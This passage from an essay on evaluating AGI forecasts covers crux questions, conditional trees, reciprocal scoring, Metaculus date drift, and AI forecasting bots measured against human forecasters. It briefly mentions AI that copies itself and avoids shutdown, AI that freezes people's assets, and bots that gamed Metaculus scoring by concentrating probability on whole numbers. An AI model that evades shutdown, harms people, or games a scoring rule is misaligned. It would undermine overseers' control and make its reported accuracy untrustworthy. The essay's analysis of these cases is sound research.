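The title of superforecaster therefore deserves less weight on AGI than on elections. The experts' dates aren't necessarily right either, since they also underestimated AI. A record on AI questions would be better evidence than either title. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Readers would then no longer have to infer skill at forecasting AI from skill at forecasting politics, but they would still have to assume that accuracy over two years carries over to twenty.

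### Records that can't separate two views

Even a long record on AI may not help if the people in dispute expect much the same from the next few years. Suppose someone who expects AGI soon gives each of 20 benchmark events a 55% chance, and someone who expects it late gives each a 45% chance. If 11 happen, the odds in favour of the first person are

(0.55 / 0.45)¹¹ × (0.45 / 0.55)⁹ = (0.55 / 0.45)² ≈ 1.5 to 1.

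This may be why people who expected human-level AI early and people who expected it late did about equally well in AI Digest's survey. Asking more questions of this kind helps only slowly. Even if 55% is exactly right, the odds typically reach 6 to 1 only after about 90 independent questions.

When two people give an event probabilities of 60% and 10%, the outcome of that single question favours the first person's forecast by 6 to 1 if the event happens, and the second's by 2.25 to 1 (0.9 / 0.4) if it doesn't. Organisers who want to learn about AGI should therefore spend less effort on adding questions and more on finding the few on which people strongly disagree.

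### Crux questions

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work on a problem together. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics of AI risk, including nine superforecasters. The other 11 were experts who were very concerned about AI. The two sides spent eight weeks looking for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Such questions are called cruxes. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

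The value of a crux depends on how far each answer would move a person's estimate and how likely that answer is. In an example from the study, a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. They think an event has a 20% chance of happening, and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates must average to the original (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25), because someone who expects to end up with a lower estimate should already hold one.

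One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if it did, and the concerned participants would worry less if it did not. But the participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability were even weaker cruxes.

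The likely reason is that the two sides disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, and barely about whether it would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A perfect record of forecasting AI abilities up to 2030 would leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

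The 5% figure depends on what people predict they will believe in 2030, and their predictions may be wrong. The debate itself changed their estimates very little. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates attributed this to growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. People who disagree only about the date of AGI might find better cruxes, because an early arrival should produce visible signs within a few years.

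### Conditional trees

A conditional tree arranges cruxes in a sequence, so that each answer changes the probabilities of later ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give an illustration with three steps:

1. AI has a 50% chance of becoming strong at software engineering by 2030, as measured by a programming benchmark.
2. If it does, the chance that the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45%. Otherwise it is 10%.
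3. The chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 is 20% with strong AI and fast growth, 8% with strong AI alone, 5% with fast growth alone and 1% with neither.

Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives a 13.4% chance of catastrophe if AI becomes strong at software engineering and 1.4% if it doesn't. Forecasters would therefore learn a lot from the benchmark result, provided their probabilities for the later branches are right. The paper contrasts this with a tree that starts by asking whether the Red Sox will win the World Series.

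In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the method to AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asked each what plausible events would change their estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own estimate of the risk. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

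The researchers measured each question's value against that of being told whether AI will cause extinction, and even a ninefold improvement left the values small. One of the best questions asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. It had about 3.6% of the value of knowing the final answer, while the best platform question had about 0.3%. These figures come from only eight people, all fairly sceptical about AI risk. The method also takes a lot of work, since it required more than 20 interviews before anyone made a forecast.

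Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast four of the most informative questions, and to say how each answer would change the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. In the 2030s, readers will be able to check whether forecasters changed their minds as they said they would. A tree about AGI would need new questions, such as how well AI does whole jobs rather than single tasks.

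### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two separate groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median. This gives people a score without waiting for the outcome, so two groups could forecast the date of AGI and be scored the next day.

Forecasters may coordinate on an answer that requires no research. In an example from the paper, three forecasters win a prize only if they all predict the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any research. But if they know that one of the three always does the research, the other two can match that person only by doing it too.

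In the trial with 1,284 participants that Lehmann discusses, people who tried to predict superforecasters' answers gave central estimates about as accurate as those of people scored with an ordinary Brier score, and slightly less accurate ranges. But they were forecasting things such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases less than four weeks ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write that "no one yet knows how fast predictive links will fade" at longer lead times.

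The method also discourages people from using what only they know. An employee of an AI company who has seen an unannounced breakthrough would score better by leaving it out of the forecast, because the other group hasn't seen it. The researchers' remedy is to make the groups large. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding some piece of information, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them will. A large group is therefore likely to find an obscure article, but its size doesn't help with trade secrets.

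Like proxy scores, reciprocal scores reward people for agreeing with a crowd even when it is wrong. Anyone scored against the superforecasters of the 2022 tournament would have done best by giving AI about a 2% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025. In that tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' views also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. They may have had better judgment, or their views may only have been closer to those of a crowd that had underestimated AI.

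### Predictable drift in Metaculus's AGI dates

Outsiders can also check how forecasters revise their probabilities while a question is still open. As in the crux example, someone who gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 but expects to say 30% next year should say 30% now. A good forecaster's upward and downward revisions should therefore cancel out over many questions, and past revisions shouldn't predict future ones.

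The size of the revisions can also show whether a forecaster overreacts to news. If a forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up to p(1 − p) on average. From 20%, that is 0.16. Someone who goes from 20% to 60%, back to 20% and up to 60% again before the event fails to happen has a total of 0.84. One such case proves nothing, but totals that are too high on average over many questions are a sign of overreaction. Passing this test doesn't show skill, though, because someone who says 50% until every question resolves also passes.

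These tests apply to the probability of a fixed event and don't carry over directly to a median date. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, which puts their median about 13.5 years away. If a year passes without AGI and they learn nothing else, their median is still 13.5 years away, so the date has moved a year later. Some movement towards later dates is therefore normal in years with little new evidence.

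Metaculus's date has moved the other way. The 80,000 Hours review of AGI forecasts puts the median about 50 years away in 2020 and at 2031 by December 2024, a shift of almost 40 years. By October 2026 the median had moved only slightly further, to November 2030.

A fall this large doesn't prove that the forecasters of 2020 were careless. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd had given AGI by November 2030 a 10% chance in 2020. A tenth of all forecasts that start at 10% should come true, and half of those that later reach 50% should, so at most a fifth of the forecasts that start at 10% can reach 50%. A rise from 10% to 50% would be unusual but not shocking. If the crowd had started at 2%, at most 4% of such forecasts could reach 50%, and a rise that large would give readers good reason to suspect the original forecast.

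The fall in the median date wasn't easy to use for predicting later medians either. Someone who extrapolated the trend in December 2024, when the date was moving about nine years earlier every year, would have predicted that by October 2026 the median would be more than a decade in the past.

The Community Prediction can also drift without any individual making a mistake. People who expect AGI soon may have joined after ChatGPT came out, and old forecasts stay in the median until the people who made them return. A test for predictable drift needs to follow the same people's probabilities for the same event. Other groups' revisions, such as the 13-year change between AI Impacts' surveys, add less support than they seem to, because all the groups saw much of the same news.

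Forecasters can revise their views without changing the date they predict. Metaculus's median date for "weakly general" AI hardly moved in the year to October 2026. A year without such a system would normally have pushed the date back, so something must have made the crowd more confident.

The revisions on Metaculus are good evidence that its users in 2020 did not expect the AI of 2024. They are much weaker evidence that AGI will arrive in 2030, because people who have just discovered that their forecasts were decades too late can overcorrect.

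## Records built by AI forecasting systems

Few people have answered enough questions about AI to show whether they are skilled or lucky. AI systems that forecast elections, prices and company results can answer thousands of questions, so outsiders can measure their accuracy much sooner. If the best systems now match the best human forecasters, it makes sense to ask them about AGI too.

### How a system makes a forecast

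Most AI forecasting systems are ordinary language models inside a program that guides them through the research. Metaculus runs a simple version to compare models, in three steps:

1. The program searches the internet for recent news about the question.
2. The model receives the news, the resolution criteria and about 30 lines of instructions. It has to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about. Then it gives a probability.
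3. The program repeats the second step five times and submits a combined forecast, so a single odd answer matters less.

Forecasting companies build more elaborate systems. Cassi AI's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and filters out old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning to produce the final number. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system that instead keeps a written estimate and revises it while searching.

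Some developers add a calibration step, as in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). One common method, Platt scaling, turns the raw probability p into a new probability p′:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b.

The developer chooses a and b to give the best scores on past questions. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a raw forecast of 70% becomes 78%, which helps if the system's forecasts are usually too close to 50%. If they are usually too extreme, the developer needs a value of a below 1.

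These systems produce forecasts quickly and cheaply. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and $8 to produce a forecast of 7%, citing 212 sources. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

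### Backtests and live records

A live record contains only forecasts made before anyone knew the outcomes. In a backtest, a system forecasts events that have already happened, using information that predates them. Developers can run thousands of these forecasts in a day, change the instructions, and run the same questions again on a model with no memory of the first attempt.

The weakness of backtests is leakage, when information about the outcome reaches the system. This can happen in several ways:

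- A model's training data is supposed to end at a cutoff date, but developers may train it further on later text.
- A search can return a page with the wrong date, or an old article that someone has since updated. A report written before an election might now carry a link to a story about the winner.
- Someone who writes the questions afterwards can give away the answers. An obscure company might appear in a question about bankruptcies only because it went bankrupt.

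Even a little leakage can change a ranking. Suppose a system's true Brier score is 0.12, but leaks reveal the answers to 10% of the questions and it gets those almost perfectly right. Its score improves to about 0.108, which puts it ahead of a forecaster who scored 0.11 without leaks. Developers can also overestimate a system without any leakage. If they test 50 versions on one set of questions and pick the best, its score is partly due to luck.

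*AIA Forecaster* claims accuracy equal to that of superforecasters, but the comparison used questions that had already resolved. On a harder set of questions from prediction markets, the system did worse than the market consensus. But combining its forecasts with the consensus was more accurate than the consensus alone, so the system was doing more than repeating market prices.

The main protection against leakage is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute does this on ForecastBench, with 500 questions in each round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The institute waits 50 days after a system's submission before ranking it on the main leaderboard.

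Metaculus takes further precautions in its bot tournaments. In spring 2026 it opened one question to bots every two hours, day and night, and closed each after an hour and a half. It hid the forecasts of its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their excellent records and clear explanations, so that bots couldn't copy them. It also chose the team of ten bots to compare with the Pros by their results on other questions, so that a bot couldn't join through luck on the questions used for the comparison.

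Bots can exploit the scoring even on live questions. Some bots answered numerical questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, by putting all their probability on whole numbers. The question format allowed decimals, so this raised their scores even though they knew no more about the answer. Metaculus changes the format when it notices this.

ForecastBench has a different problem, which is that a high score can come mostly from the market prices it provides. On questions from prediction markets, it shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus measured how much the prices help, using the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which always saying 50% gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. ForecastBench's own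 simple bots typically scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so the prices don't make the comparison with them unfair.

### Results against people

In 2025, language models did worse than experts on a set of 464 Metaculus questions. That result is now history. Metaculus's tournaments have compared a team of the best bots with a team of Pros in six seasons:

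| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the bots' probability for the actual outcome and the Pros' probability for it. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. The spring result comes from 99 questions, and its interval includes a modest lead for either side. The timing may have helped the bots a little, because the Pros had three days for each question and the bots forecast in the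 last hour and a half. A Pro who didn't return to a question could miss late news.

The near-tie applies only to the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with Cassi AI's in the lead. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The p-value for its overall result was 0.41, which is consistent with equal accuracy but also with a small advantage for either side. The comparison with superforecasters uses older human forecasts.

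Dominus reports that 39 superforecasters made forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions have resolved. AI systems have since answered up to 3,076 market questions, none of them the same as those 57, so the comparison depends on adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating normally make them more accurate. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. The institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

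A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, noted that nearly every leading AI model from six months before could beat the public's median forecast when it had tools. The Metaculus community is harder to beat. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that models with a standard prompt could pass its community by April and its Pro forecasters by mid-2027. In May, Astral Codex Ten interpreted the results as showing that models were still approaching the community's forecast.

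The most publicised result came on 5 September 2026, when an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Among hundreds of entrants, other AI systems finished second and fifth, and people finished third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total.

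One win is weak evidence that AI is better than people at forecasting. The Cup has only about 50 questions a season, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best. Preseen's system came third in the spring and missed the top five in the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such placings to "exhibition results". In July, Metaculus users had given the win only a 15% chance, so it is also a small example of how people forecast AI.

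It is still unclear whether AI will far outperform people at forecasting. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical about near-term superintelligence, have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. The bots' small, statistically insignificant gain between spring and summer 2026 is consistent with that prediction, but also with steady improvement measured on too few questions to detect it reliably.

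Some developers offer trading profits as evidence instead. One of Preseen's developers is said to have turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and FutureSearch reports a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio. Nobody has published the full list of trades behind these claims, and developers who lost money have little reason to talk to journalists. Even if the profits are real, they may come from speed rather than forecasting skill. Alexander reports that the Preseen developer said he couldn't repeat his gains because his system had already taken the easy profits.

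### Whether these records help with AGI

The main obstacle to judging AI systems' long-range forecasts is now the kind of question they have answered, rather than the number that have resolved. Questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved within months and were typically about things like how many cars Tesla would deliver or whether OpenAI would file to go public. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark's resolved questions lean towards the shortest lead times. Ten thousand more questions like these would give a more precise measure of short-range accuracy, but would not make it better evidence of how accurate forecasts about 2040 are.

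These systems also seem to forecast AI progress poorly. Astral Codex Ten reports that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which the blog counts as a failure. One possible cause is the assumption that change is slow. Metaculus's instructions for its own bots include the advice that "the world changes slowly most of the time". The same assumption seems to have misled superforecasters about AI, and it is hard to remove. When a forecaster tells a system to assume that AI will advance quickly, the system reportedly just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow.

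Forecasts of AGI often depend on conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown. In a test about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game and play on many times, with and without one change, to see what happens under both conditions. They can't do this in the real world, and forecasting success in a game may not carry over to AI policy.

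Agreement between AI systems is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters, because the systems may share errors. Preseen's system gave an 8.8% chance that the rate of colds would halve, close to FutureSearch's 7%, but the two may have used similar models and the same articles. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring tournament, the ten most successful respondents outside its own staff all said they used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. If ten systems all put AGI in the 2040s and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, their forecasts would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

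One bot's record can also combine the results of several different forecasters, because Metaculus lets bot makers change their models and instructions during a season. In the spring tournament, Metaculus gave 65 bots the same prompt. The bot using GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the others, while the one using the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6, both at high reasoning effort. The difference could be luck, but it gives no support for assuming that each new model is at least as good as the last. Settings matter too, since GPT-5.1 at its standard effort scored only 4.6.

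A new model can quickly build its own record on short-range questions. ForecastBench gives preliminary results after about ten days, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a smaller bot tournament that runs every two weeks. But if a system from 2026 forecasts the next 20 years, people will have to wait until 2046 to grade it, and by then they will probably be using very different systems.

Researchers could train a model only on text from before, say, 1990, ask it about the following 25 years, and grade its answers the same day instead of waiting decades. Because this would be a backtest, they would have to keep every later document out of the training data, and the model would have much less text to learn from than today's systems. A good result would show that AI can sometimes forecast decades ahead. To use that result as a reason to trust forecasts about AGI, people would still have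 to assume that a current model, trained on different data, has the same ability.
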